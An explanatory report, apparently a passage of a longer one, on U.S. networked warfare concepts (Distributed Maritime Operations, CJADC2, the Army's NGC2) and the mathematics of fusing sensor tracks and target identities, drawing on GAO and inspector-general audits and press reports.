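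Clarity worries more about the people who receive the data. He argues that better communications have made naval commanders more hesitant in the past, citing the battles of Jutland in 1916 and Savo Island in 1942, where officers with limited information failed to act, partly because they assumed their superiors knew more. He expects China to contest the radio spectrum across the Pacific, and concludes that DMO will fail if commanders try to run it from the centre. He proposes a model based on starling flocks, in which each bird follows only its seven nearest neighbours. Ships near a target would form a temporary group, share data over short distances, attack, and scatter again, reporting to headquarters when they could. Such a group would have fewer possible chains than a fleet-wide web, but the links would be shorter and harder to jam.

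### Is the concept too vague?

Filipoff's main criticism is that officers across the Navy understand DMO differently, and that it lacks the "coherence and concrete focus" to guide the fleet's development. In his view, a useful concept identifies specific problems and specific methods for solving them, which settles arguments about what to buy and how to train. He warned in an earlier article, *Fighting DMO, Pt. 1*, that concepts like DMO can become "bumper stickers" for programmes people already wanted. Clarity similarly complained that the Navy had offered little to the captains who would have to carry out DMO. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) asks whether Congress knows enough to judge DMO, and whether the concept allows for an opponent's attacks on the network.

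The Navy can reply that the main ideas have been stable. Filipoff himself finds the same three in statements by successive leaders: massing fires from dispersed forces, complicating the opponent's targeting, and connecting platforms across domains. In its 2024 Navigation Plan, the Navy went further. It described DMO as dispersing the fleet while concentrating its effects, treated the operations centres as warfighting platforms, and promised to refine the concept. But planners still cannot tell from this how far apart ships should be, or whether the next billion dollars should go to missiles, decoys or communications.

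Admiral Daryl Caudle, who became Chief of Naval Operations in August 2025, has given other documents more prominence. In January 2026 he summarised a Navy Warfighting Concept in the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4*, a message to the fleet. In February he issued a set of Fighting Instructions, which he introduced in an address covered by the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy’s “Fighting Instructions”* (2026). Ceder (2026) reports in *Caudle introduces new deterrence initiative aimed at influencing adversaries* that a companion concept on deterring opponents came in December.

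Caudle did not name DMO in his January message or in an August 2026 speech reviewing his first year, but he kept much of its substance. He describes battle groups that can mass their effects or disperse to complicate targeting, with distributed sensors and commanders who may act on their own when communications fail. The omission does not prove that the Navy has dropped DMO. The 2024 plan had already separated DMO, which covers the fleet's own tactics, from the Navy Warfighting Concept, which explains how the Navy fits into joint and allied operations. Still, the Navy called DMO its "foundational operating concept" in 2022, and Caudle does not present it that way in either statement.

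He has partly accepted the demand for clarity. In the August speech, published by the U.S. Navy, he said sailors need to know before a war how they will fight, including when headquarters cannot direct them. The detailed answer is in a concept available only on a classified network, which leaders must read and apply in wargames and exercises, according to the U.S. Navy's *Publication of the Navy Warfighting Concept Version 1.0* (2026). The concept may address the complaint in *Clarity* if it reaches ship captains. Outsiders cannot tell whether it addresses the complaint from Filipoff, who had already cautioned that secrecy does not make a concept useful or widely understood.

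A dispute over battleships shows why the vagueness matters. In December 2025 President Trump announced a class of 30,000- to 40,000-ton ships as part of a planned "Golden Fleet". Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, argued in CSIS's *The Golden Fleet’s Battleship Will Never Sail* that a few large, expensive ships would contradict the Navy's move toward distributed firepower. His colleague Benjamin Jensen replied in CSIS's *Why the Golden Fleet Will Sail* that DMO still calls for massed effects and a large missile ship could support smaller ones farther forward. He cited the "arsenal ship" of the 1990s, a design with up to 500 missile launch cells that would have received targets from other platforms through CEC.

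Both men can cite the Navy's public descriptions of DMO, an example of the ambiguity Filipoff complained about. Cancian has the better case on survivability, because if one battleship carries most of a force's missiles, the other shooters are poor substitutes for it, however many network links connect them. Jensen's case depends on keeping the battleship out of the opponent's reach and having enough smaller ships forward. Caudle's January message places carriers and battleships at the centre of the new battle groups.

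### From stopping missiles to sinking ships

CEC helped ships shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Much of DMO is about attacking other ships, which changes the problem in several ways.

One difference is the number of shooters. A single ship may be enough to stop an incoming missile, but an attacker usually needs many missiles at once to get through a fleet's defences. Filipoff says a typical American carrier group has three or four escorts, each with nearly 100 launch cells, many holding anti-air missiles. He therefore thinks the saying "to be seen is to be killed" applies less at sea than on land, since an opponent may know exactly where a ship is and still lack the firepower to sink it.

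Massing fires uses up much of the web's redundancy. If an attack needs missiles from at least three of the four shooters in the earlier example, its chance of having the necessary nodes falls from 88% to 58%, and to 40% if everything depends on the one unreliable network. If it needs all four, the chance is 21% even with perfect communications. DMO therefore needs more spare shooters than an air-defence network, and enough missiles to arm them. The Congressional Research Service asks how much limited stocks of long-range weapons will constrain DMO over the next five to ten years.

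The missiles should also arrive together. At 500 knots, a missile takes 60 minutes to cover 500 nautical miles and 24 minutes to cover 200. A ship 200 miles from the target must wait 36 minutes after the farther ship fires, and any change of plan has to reach it in that time. When Filipoff reviewed the record in 2023, no navy had tried this on a large scale in battle. The attacks that hit HMS *Sheffield*, USS *Stark* and the Russian cruiser *Moskva* involved very few missiles, and he attributes their success mainly to poor awareness and unprepared crews on the ships that were hit.

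The 500-mile flight takes an hour, and in that time a target making 20 knots can move up to 20 nautical miles in any direction. It could end up anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square nautical miles (4,300 km²). Because ships are slow, an anti-ship network can use older data than CEC can, but not data that are an hour old.

The area grows with the square of the delay. If the last sighting was 30 minutes old at launch, the circle would cover about 2,800 square nautical miles when the missile arrived. If the missile received a new position ten minutes before arrival, it would have to search only about 35 square nautical miles. Knowing the target's course and speed would also narrow the search, as long as the target did not turn.

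A sensor much closer to the target has to supply that new position. Harrison says an aircraft at 40,000 ft can see about 240 miles across the surface, which is less than half the distance in this example, so an E-2 flying above the firing ship would not see the target. The sensor would have to be a satellite, a submarine or an aircraft far forward, where the opponent can most easily attack it or jam its reports.

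Merchant ships, fishing boats and neutral warships may be sailing in the same circle. A small object racing toward a warship just above the waves can be identified by its behaviour, but a warship and a tanker can follow the same route at the same speed. If the network loses the target for 20 minutes in a busy shipping lane, someone must confirm that a ship found near the expected position is the target. Filipoff recommends that the Navy use decoys and false radio emissions to make its fleet look larger. An opponent can do the same, adding false warships to the civilian traffic.

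In return, people have more time than the 86 seconds available against the sea-skimmer. Before launching, a commander can compare reports, ask for another look at the target or consult a superior. If the missile will receive no updates, a ten-minute check enlarges the search area from about 1,250 to 1,700 square nautical miles, but if a sensor keeps following the target, the same check barely reduces accuracy. The greater pressure may come from fear that the opponent will fire first. After launch, the commander may still have most of an hour to redirect the missile or call it off, if it can receive orders and the network still works.

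## What is JADC2, and can any sensor now reach any shooter?

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a Pentagon concept for sharing data among forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, so that commanders can find targets and act on them faster. It is not a single system to buy or install. The Pentagon set out the concept's goals in 2019. In January 2020 it chartered a team from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands (the 11 headquarters that direct American operations) to coordinate the work. In 2023 it added "combined", the military word for working with allies, and the name became CJADC2. An official said the Pentagon wanted to signal that it fights alongside allies all the time (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*).

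Officials at first described the aim of JADC2 as connecting "every sensor to every shooter". American forces still could not do that in late 2026. Some sensors could pass target data to some weapons, usually over purpose-built links, and in some places soldiers still moved the data by hand.

The concept arose from concerns that most units could not get enough data to act quickly on many targets, and that the services kept developing equipment without planning to share data, according to *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In a typical operations centre, analysts take information from several systems on several screens and type it into another system, which GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 is supposed to replace the typing with software that combines the data automatically.

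The official description of CJADC2 has changed. GAO collected definitions from the coordinating team's papers between 2020 and 2024. One defines CJADC2 as the ability to connect sensors, data and weapons to decision-makers at every level, and another as "the art and science of decision-making". The team also said that CJADC2 is not an acquisition programme, has no single end state, and is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the original slogan as unrealistic and unhelpful.

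One reason is the number of translators required. Suppose the services have 50 types of sensor and 30 types of weapon. Linking each sensor directly to each weapon would take 50 × 30 = 1,500 translators, and every new type of sensor would need 30 more. If each system instead translates its data into one common format, the total falls to 50 + 30 = 80, and a new type of sensor needs only one. Most current projects therefore try to build a shared data layer. But a common format cannot make a vague report accurate enough to guide a missile or give anyone permission to see the data. Many of the 1,500 links would also be unnecessary. A howitzer crew, for example, has little use for a submarine's sonar data.

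### Three services, three kinds of project

Each of the three military departments makes a different kind of contribution to CJADC2. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) is now part of a larger Battle Network, which links Air Force and Space Force programmes so that commanders can direct operations from widely separated places. ExecutiveBiz's *Accelerating Decision Advantage Across Air & Space*, an article promoting a July 2026 industry conference, puts the number of programmes at roughly 50.

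The Army's Project Convergence is best known for large exercises in which soldiers, other services, allies and companies try out equipment together. The Navy's Project Overmatch supports Distributed Maritime Operations by developing the Naval Operational Architecture, which is meant to keep dispersed ships and Marines connected under attack.

The combatant commands have also started their own projects, and GAO lists eight. The closest to the original slogan is Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network. It shows planners a continuously updated picture of targets and lets them plan attacks using weapons from different services and partner countries. In April 2025 it was a prototype on its way to becoming a formal programme. Others, such as Transportation Command's logistics dashboard, have little to do with firing weapons.

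### The "minimum viable capability"

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks challenged the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to produce a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 by the end of the year. On 21 February 2024 she announced that it was "real and ready now", with low latency and high reliability, but gave no figures for either. *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (Clark, 2024), an article from the Pentagon's own news service, describes the capability as a combination of software applications, data integration and operational concepts, and reports that Hicks would not reveal where it was or what it was for.

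Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy head, had given more detail a month earlier. She said the capability was "largely a connection of existing capabilities" that shared data in new ways. It came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which her office had revived in 2023 and ran about every three months. Breaking Defense's *First version of all-service battle network is ‘real and ready now’: Hicks* quotes her describing two of the experiments, both on long-range maritime fires in the Indo-Pacific.

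In the seventh experiment, staff sent targeting data digitally from a combatant command down to the unit that would fire. They tested whether the unit could confirm receiving the data and whether the data were good enough to fire on. The eighth, in December 2023, did the same with more weapons. Both used live data on working networks. Palmieri did not say that anyone had fired a missile, or how many attempts had failed.

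Another official, Radha Iyengar Plumb, said the capability combined the work of 20 vendors. *CJADC2 Works But Consistent Funding Needed*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reports her three criteria for a minimum viable capability: it works, its intended users endorse it, and the Pentagon can sustain it. She said recent testing was positive on the first two, but she doubted the third because the capability involved so many vendors and fit none of the usual budget categories.

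Funding was already a problem when Hicks spoke. The Pentagon had put $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in its fiscal 2024 budget, according to *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024), but Congress had not yet passed the budget nearly five months into the fiscal year. A combatant commander had told Hicks that the advances he was relying on were "dead in the water" without it, and Breaking Defense concluded that the forces apparently could not yet use what she was announcing.

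The announcement is good evidence that engineers can connect existing systems for one kind of mission in about six months, but much weaker evidence of how well those systems would work together in a war. Plumb's tests contain no threshold for speed, accuracy or the number of weapons connected, and the Pentagon published no results that outsiders could compare with the Navy's missile firings in the 1990s.

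### Fourteen months later

GAO's auditors worked from December 2022 to April 2025 and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. They found that the services and commands were pursuing their projects largely in isolation. GAO concluded that without clearer direction, the Pentagon would achieve CJADC2 much more slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

The coordinating team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, a reference architecture and several other documents, but GAO found that none of them gave the Pentagon a way to guide spending or measure progress. Air Force officials and some at the combatant commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and officials at Indo-Pacific Command were among those asking which efforts to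 prioritize.

The most useful document, released in October 2024, lists 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets continuously across domains, generating and choosing courses of action, managing rules of engagement, and sharing data with allies. The services welcomed it, but it does not specify how fast or how reliably a system must perform these functions, or by what date. The team also says that CJADC2 has no defined end state, so officials can always report progress and nobody can show that the effort has fallen short.

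GAO did find successes. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said that methods from one GIDE experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Another experiment connected two large data systems so that planners could immediately see the supply problems a proposed operation would create. Previously, they had combined information from operational and logistics staff in documents and slides.

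The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that runs its own series of experiments, reported that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation. Its officials believed that advanced AI tools could raise this to 5,000. If the team worked around the clock, it would have an average of 26 minutes for each target at 55 a day and 17 seconds at 5,000. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correctly identified.

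Few people outside these experiments heard what the participants had learned. GAO warned that other units might spend time on problems someone had already solved. Corps officials said others would find it hard to repeat what the Corps had done without written guidelines.

### Who may see the data

Some of the obstacles GAO described are technical. Contractors' systems often use proprietary interfaces, so the government cannot easily connect them to anything else. Several officials feared that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on one company's AI software, which the CDAO used in its experiments. The CDAO also changed its plans for a data integration layer after new leaders arrived, and told GAO there would be no single layer or repository for the whole department. This weakens the 80-translator solution, because if the services build five data layers instead of one, engineers must also connect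 the layers to one another.

Classification would still hinder data sharing even if all the equipment worked. Command-and-control data is often highly classified because it reveals where forces are and how American intelligence found the enemy. Each level of secrecy may have its own networks, and some data carries a further label that bars sharing it with any foreigner. That label can be difficult to remove, even if sharing the data would help the United States. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels caused some of the longest delays. The coordinating team said it had no authority to fix this, and the officials GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution.

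Allies make the problem larger. The United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but GAO notes that those two countries could not use the same network without an agreement between them. An American-led coalition with ten partners has 55 pairs of countries. The United States can negotiate agreements for the ten pairs that include it, and its partners must negotiate the other 45 among themselves.

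The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025) examines information sharing with allies, one of five lines of effort in the CJADC2 implementation plan. The Pentagon's stated ideal is that every approved partner can view and act on data from every other partner's command systems, but the inspector general found that the Pentagon was still sharing classified information through many separate bilateral networks.

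The planned remedy is to protect each piece of data separately. At present, security controls access to a network as a whole, so a country that may see only some of the data needs a separate network. Under "data-centric" security, each file or message carries a tag that specifies who may open it, and the system checks every request against the tag. Partners could then share one network, with each seeing only the data it is allowed to see.

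That works only if everyone uses the same tags, and the inspector general found no policy or standard for tagging data on these networks. The Air Force was building the common network, called SABRE, without clear criteria for deciding when it was ready. Investigators watched SABRE in a coalition demonstration in 2024 but could not determine how far it would support the plan. The Pentagon fixed one of the problems during the inquiry by approving a standard method for assessing the risks of such networks in March 2025.

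SABRE is meant to carry chat, email, files, voice and video. These would be useful to allied headquarters, but guiding a missile takes radar measurements, which are a very different kind of data. The older Link 16 is ahead of JADC2 in this respect, because many allied forces can already use it to exchange tracks.

The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations, to share lessons and to address the main obstacles. It partly agreed with the other, to create a framework for guiding spending and tracking progress. Officials said an existing process for managing groups of programmes would eventually serve that purpose. GAO accepted that it could, if it included clear guidance and a way to measure progress.

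### The Army's new network

The Army has gone furthest in turning the concept into equipment for ordinary units. Its older command systems each handled one function, such as artillery, supplies or airspace. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) explains that Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to put the data from all of them in one place. NGC2 has four layers. The transport layer is the radios and satellite links that move data, and the infrastructure layer is the computers that store and process it. The data layer puts information into a common form, and the application layer holds the programs soldiers use.

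The Army's 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions tested prototypes of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) for more than a year. In May 2026 the contractor Anduril set up its version at two sites in Colorado, with more than 160 field computers, over 2,500 devices and 40 applications, under simulated cyber and electronic attack. In July the Army held a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, with about 10,000 participants, 90 technologies and a dedicated opposing force. Afterwards the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale".

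The people closest to the test were more guarded. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Some hardware had problems in the heat. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that some parts of NGC2 might not go forward.

The Army is now delivering NGC2 in pieces. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). It has new radios and servers but must wait for the shared data layer, which matters most for connecting sensors to weapons. I Corps, which oversees Army forces in the Pacific, is due to get all four layers, with software deliveries starting in October. Its units are thousands of miles apart and may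 have poor communications, so this will be a harder test than one with a division in the desert.

Anduril won the contract for the data layer on 30 September. The contract is worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). Nine other companies will share $93.6 million over a year to write applications that run on the layer, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). Anduril argues that a common layer lets the Army add a sensor or weapon without rebuilding everything underneath, which is the same reasoning behind the translator arithmetic. Whether this holds will depend on how much work other companies have to do to connect their products.

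The Army's longer-term plan to extend the network across the force is less settled. The service hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that it had no schedule showing which units would get the network in which year and no estimate of the total cost. Army officials put the cost of the full system for the 4th Infantry Division alone at more than $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps headquarters. Later units may be cheaper, but officials also said that costs could exceed several billion dollars a year.

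An Anduril executive said in October that there was no "locked plan" for the divisions that follow I Corps (Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*). The I Corps commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, wants NGC2 throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 but said the pace would depend on resources he does not control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army had asked for $904 million for NGC2 in fiscal 2027, and Congress had not yet decided on the request.

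### 3,500 hours for part of a chain

A soldier from the 82nd Airborne Division's 1st Brigade has described in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, what it was like to connect a sensor to a shooter without that support. The brigade had to do this before and during a deployment to Central Command for Operation Epic Fury.

The brigade started with an almost entirely manual chain. A drone sent back video, and junior paratroopers with less than a year's experience in this work watched it for possible targets. They wrote the coordinates in notebooks and read them out over the radio. The message then passed by voice through several command posts before it reached the unit that would fire. The brigade first tried sending some requests straight to the firing unit. This saved time, but the soldiers receiving them had more messages to handle on a more crowded network.

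The brigade then tried to link its equipment digitally. Its sensors, cloud services, targeting software and artillery computers came from different programmes at different times, so each connection needed its own configuration and repeated testing. The work took about 3,500 hours, or some 88 weeks for one person working full time. Afterwards, drone video and targeting data could reach a secure military cloud, but soldiers still had to check the data and correct errors introduced when one system translated another's format. They then had to pass the target to the artillery computers by hand, because the systems could not exchange data reliably. The author judged the process too slow for combat in the region.

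The brigade also had Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software, and connected some but not most of its sensors to it. Much of the delay was administrative rather than engineering work. Small changes in how data moved could take weeks of coordination, and some questions went up to Pentagon offices while the brigade was in a combat zone.

This is one unit's account, and its author uses it to argue that brigades should have more money and division commanders more authority over such connections. The author concedes that the 25th Infantry Division has demonstrated a fully digital chain for its artillery, though with special funding, engineers on hand and a training area. The technology can connect a drone to a gun, but in 2026 this took more help than most units had. The approvals that slowed the brigade also had a purpose, because a new connection can let in an attacker or corrupt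 a target's coordinates.

### Minutes, seconds or milliseconds

Other accounts of the same technology are far more enthusiastic. Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, claims that NGC2 has cut the time from sensor to shooter "from minutes to milliseconds". The article later gives the improvement as minutes to seconds, which would be up to a thousand times slower than the first figure. The two 4th Infantry Division officers Osborn quotes say only that things now happen faster and more accurately.

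Software can compare a target with a list of available weapons in milliseconds, so the claim may be true of that step, but it cannot be true of a whole kill chain that uses the satellite terminals III Armored Corps is receiving. They work with satellites in geosynchronous orbit, nearly 36,000 km up, and a radio signal needs about 240 milliseconds to travel there and back down. Looking at the target, approving the attack and firing the gun all add more time. A kill-chain time means little unless the reader knows where the measurement starts and stops and whether it includes the human decision.

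### The nearest thing to the slogan

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) already comes closer to linking any sensor to the best shooter, though only for air defence. The Army traditionally bought air-defence weapons as closed sets, in which a battery's launchers depended on that battery's radar. IBCS brings engage on remote from ships to land by combining data from several radars into one track, so a launcher can fire at a target that its own battery's radar cannot see.

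IBCS can do this because its task resembles that of Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). Its targets are aircraft and missiles, its main sensors are radars, and the units that use it share a mission. "Any sensor" here means any sensor that engineers have connected to IBCS and tested with it. IBCS does not help an infantry brigade find a mortar or a destroyer sink a ship.

### How good a template was the Navy's system?

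CJADC2 shares a slogan with CEC and Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air (NIFC-CA) but differs from them in most other respects, which suggests that they were not its template.

| | CEC and NIFC-CA | CJADC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | Mainly radar measurements and tracks | Also images, video, intelligence reports, supply records, plans and orders |
| Speed | Fast enough to guide a missile in flight | Anything from seconds for a shot to days for a plan |
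| Interfaces | Three kill chains with a few types of sensor and missile | Hundreds of systems |
| Live testing | Missile firings at drones, some with published results | Experiments on live networks and field exercises, with few published measures |
| Unity of command | Ships in one group under one commander | Several services, 11 combatant commands, intelligence agencies and allies |
| Identification | Aircraft and missiles | Also vehicles, ships and people, often among civilians |

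The type of data matters most, because it determines what software can do automatically. CEC can weigh one radar's measurements against another's by their accuracy, but no common scale exists for comparing a drone's video, an intercepted radio signal and a scout's report. NIFC-CA's engineers devised a measure of track quality, and the idea carries over to CJADC2. But CJADC2 would need a similar measure for every kind of target and weapon, and GAO's list of 12 functions contains nothing so specific.

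CJADC2 doesn't have to be as fast as CEC, which had to keep pace with a missile in flight. Many CJADC2 users are planning attacks for later in the day, and Central Command and the XVIII Airborne Corps count targets per day. For them, replacing a notebook and a radio call with a digital message is a large improvement, even if the message takes several seconds.

The two efforts are more alike in their management, since CJADC2's coordinating team, like NIFC-CA's office, does not control the budgets of the programmes it is trying to connect. But NIFC-CA had a short list of components, most of them belonging to the Navy, and could test whether they worked together by trying to hit a drone over the horizon. The CJADC2 team has no equivalent test, and it has to persuade services that, as GAO found, tend to put their own programmes first.

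CJADC2 could most easily copy the Navy in its testing. The Mountain Top engineers published what went wrong as well as what they hit. The GIDE experiments and the Fort Irwin exercise were more realistic in some ways, with working networks and many more participants, but the public results are mostly officials' judgements. Independent checks may also become rarer. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that staff cuts in weapons testing were letting systems reach the forces with "undocumented shortfalls".

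The Navy's experience is least helpful on identification. CEC did little to help operators tell whether an aircraft was hostile, but they usually had a limited number of objects to consider, in airspace where a fast, low-flying one was already suspicious. A truck on a road is not suspicious in the same way. If CJADC2 raises the number of targets from 55 a day to 5,000, a person or a machine must judge whether each one is hostile. In the 82nd Airborne's brigade, the work began with a junior paratrooper watching a drone's video.

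## How does software combine many sensors into one track and identity?

Track fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one track and one identity. CEC's software mainly combines radar measurements. Kill webs and CJADC2 must produce the same result from radars, cameras, satellites and radio receivers, which measure different things at different times.

In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues divide the kill chain into 28 functions, including classifying an object, identifying it and updating its track. They stress that these functions overlap and repeat, and that each can add uncertainty.

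### One update, step by step

Many trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, a method that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from imperfect measurements. The filter is easiest to understand with one aircraft and one dimension, the aircraft's distance from a radar.

The software first predicts where the aircraft should be now. Suppose that its estimates four seconds ago had errors of 60 m in distance and 20 m/s in speed. These errors are standard deviations, so the true value lies within that margin of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. Over four seconds, the speed error produces a further 80 m error in distance. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the prediction has an error of √(60² + 80²) = 100 m.

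The radar now reports three detections, at 120 m, 300 m and 900 m beyond the predicted position. The prediction has an error of 100 m and the radar 50 m, so a genuine detection should typically fall within √(100² + 50²) ≈ 112 m of the prediction. The software sets a limit called a gate, here at three times that distance, or 335 m, and rejects the detection at 900 m. A gate of this width admits about 99.7% of genuine detections. If the radar loses the aircraft for 12 seconds, the gate must widen to about 760 m. In two dimensions, the wider gate would cover about five times the area and could admit about five times as many false alarms and other aircraft.

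Two detections remain, and the software has to associate one of them with the track. The one at 120 m is about 20 times as likely to be the aircraft as the other, so the choice is easy. It is harder when aircraft fly close together, because one detection may fit two tracks. If the software matches each track to its nearest detection, one track may be left with an implausible match. Better software compares complete sets of pairings and picks the set with the best overall fit. It can also keep several possible pairings until later detections show which is right. But two choices at each of ten radar sweeps produce 1,024 possible histories, so the software must keep discarding the unlikely ones.

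An association error can harm a track's identity more than its position. If a fighter and an airliner cross paths and the software swaps their tracks, both positions on the screen are still accurate, but each aircraft now has the other's label.

Finally, the software updates the track with the chosen detection. It weights each value by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error:

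combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their errors. With errors of 100 m for the prediction and 50 m for the detection, the weights are 20% and 80%. The software moves the track 96 m of the 120 m to the detection, and the error falls to about 45 m. The same rule applies to two sensors measuring the same object. If their errors are 100 m and 50 m, the combined error is also about 45 m, so even the less accurate sensor helps a little.

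This holds only if the errors are independent and average to zero. Suppose the better sensor is misaligned by a tenth of a degree. At 100 km that shifts its reports sideways by 175 m, and because they carry 80% of the weight, the combined position is off by 140 m. The software still gives the error as 45 m. Gridlock, CEC's alignment step, is meant to remove such errors.

### From position to identity

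To classify an object is to decide what kind of thing it is, such as a fighter or an airliner. Combat identification goes further and decides whether it is hostile, friendly or neutral. The rule for combining evidence about identity is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the report is if the object is hostile

Suppose 20% of the unidentified aircraft in an area are hostile, or odds of 1 to 4. A receiver picks up a radar signal that a hostile aircraft is four times as likely to emit as any other aircraft. The odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. A second, independent report, perhaps about how the aircraft is flying, is also four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. The odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80%.

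The result depends as much on the starting figure as on the reports. In busy civilian airspace where only 2% of unidentified aircraft are hostile, the same two reports raise the probability that an aircraft is hostile to only about 25%. Someone has to choose the starting figure, and one that suits a battle may be badly wrong near a commercial air route.

Suppose instead that the two reports stem from the same observation. A patrol aircraft picks up the radar signal and reports it directly to a cruiser. A destroyer receives the same report, adds it to its own track and passes the track to the cruiser. Both messages carry the same evidence, so the probability should stay at 50%. If the cruiser's software treats them as independent, it calculates 80%, and a third copy would raise that to 94%.

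### The same report, counted twice

A kill web is prone to this double counting because it sends data by several routes for redundancy, and each added route makes it more likely that a unit receives the same observation twice. The error is also hard to notice when each unit fuses the data it receives and forwards only the result, because the next unit can't pick out the original observation.

The same problem affects position estimates. If two ships have independent tracks of an object, each with an error of 100 m, exchanging and combining them once correctly reduces the error to 71 m. If the ships keep exchanging their combined tracks and treat every message as new evidence, the error they calculate shrinks each time. After five exchanges it is 18 m, but the true error is still 71 m because neither radar has taken a new measurement.

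Because of that false precision, the software sets its gate too narrowly. With a sensor error of 50 m, it would reject about one genuine detection in 15, compared with one in 370 for a correct gate. It may then start a second track on the same aircraft.

CEC largely avoids double counting by sending measurements instead of finished tracks, so each unit can count each measurement once. Link 16 normally gives responsibility for reporting an object to one unit at a time, the one with the best track. This prevents most duplicates but wastes whatever the other units could have added. Neither solution covers a web that joins several networks, where a track may cross from one network to another and come back in a different format.

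Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a more general safeguard, covariance intersection, in 1997. It combines two estimates without knowing how far they depend on each other:

combined error = 1 ÷ √(w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²), with w between 0 and 1

The software chooses w to minimize the combined error. Because the two weights add up to one, a second copy of the same report adds no information. A similar method for identity takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds.

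| Two reports combined | If they are independent | If they are copies | With the safeguard, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, each with an error of 100 m | 71 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| Identity, starting at 20%, each report four times likelier if hostile | 80% | 50% | 50% |

However, covariance intersection discards useful information when the reports are in fact independent. If two sensors have errors of 100 m and 50 m in one dimension, it keeps only the better sensor's estimate, with its 50 m error. It helps more when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar is accurate to 50 m along its line of sight and 400 m across it, and a second radar with the same accuracy views the target at a right angle to the first. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 70 m in both directions, compared with 50 m if the software could be sure the errors were independent.

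Provenance records can recover that lost accuracy. Each report carries a list of the sensors, times and measurements behind it, and the receiving unit removes anything it has already counted. A unit can also send only what it has learned since its last message. Both methods use bandwidth and require every network to preserve the records. The secrecy rules that hinder CJADC2 also interfere, because an intelligence agency may withhold a report's source to protect that source. The receiving unit then can't tell whether the report confirms a satellite image or merely repeats it.

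Even complete records would not reveal every dependence between sensors. Two cameras may observe a vehicle separately, but if both use the same recognition software, their errors are likely to be the same.

### What machine learning adds

A conventional tracker associates detections mostly by position and movement. A trained neural network can also compare what objects look like, or the characteristics of the signals they emit. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus tested this in 2017 on video of pedestrians. They kept the Kalman filter and the gate but added a network that compared people's appearance, which reduced the number of times the tracker confused one person with another by 45%. The same approach could help a drone find the right truck again after the truck passes under trees, but it would help less with identical trucks in a convoy.

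Classifiers take an image, a radar return or a radio signal and give a score for each kind of object. Software can combine these scores with other evidence only if it has the classifier's error rates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers. A classifier that recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for them will flag 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so only about 27% of its alerts are correct.

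Johnson and colleagues used their own judgement, not performance tests, to score how well eight AI methods might suit each of their 28 functions. Error rates have to come from tests of particular classifiers, whose results depend heavily on conditions.

The standard public test for radar images, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s. Researchers usually train a classifier on ten types of vehicle seen from 17° above the horizontal and test it on the same types seen from 15°. Modern networks often score above 99%. The test is easy partly because the two angles are close, and partly because the images of each type came from a limited number of places, so a network can use the background to identify the vehicle.

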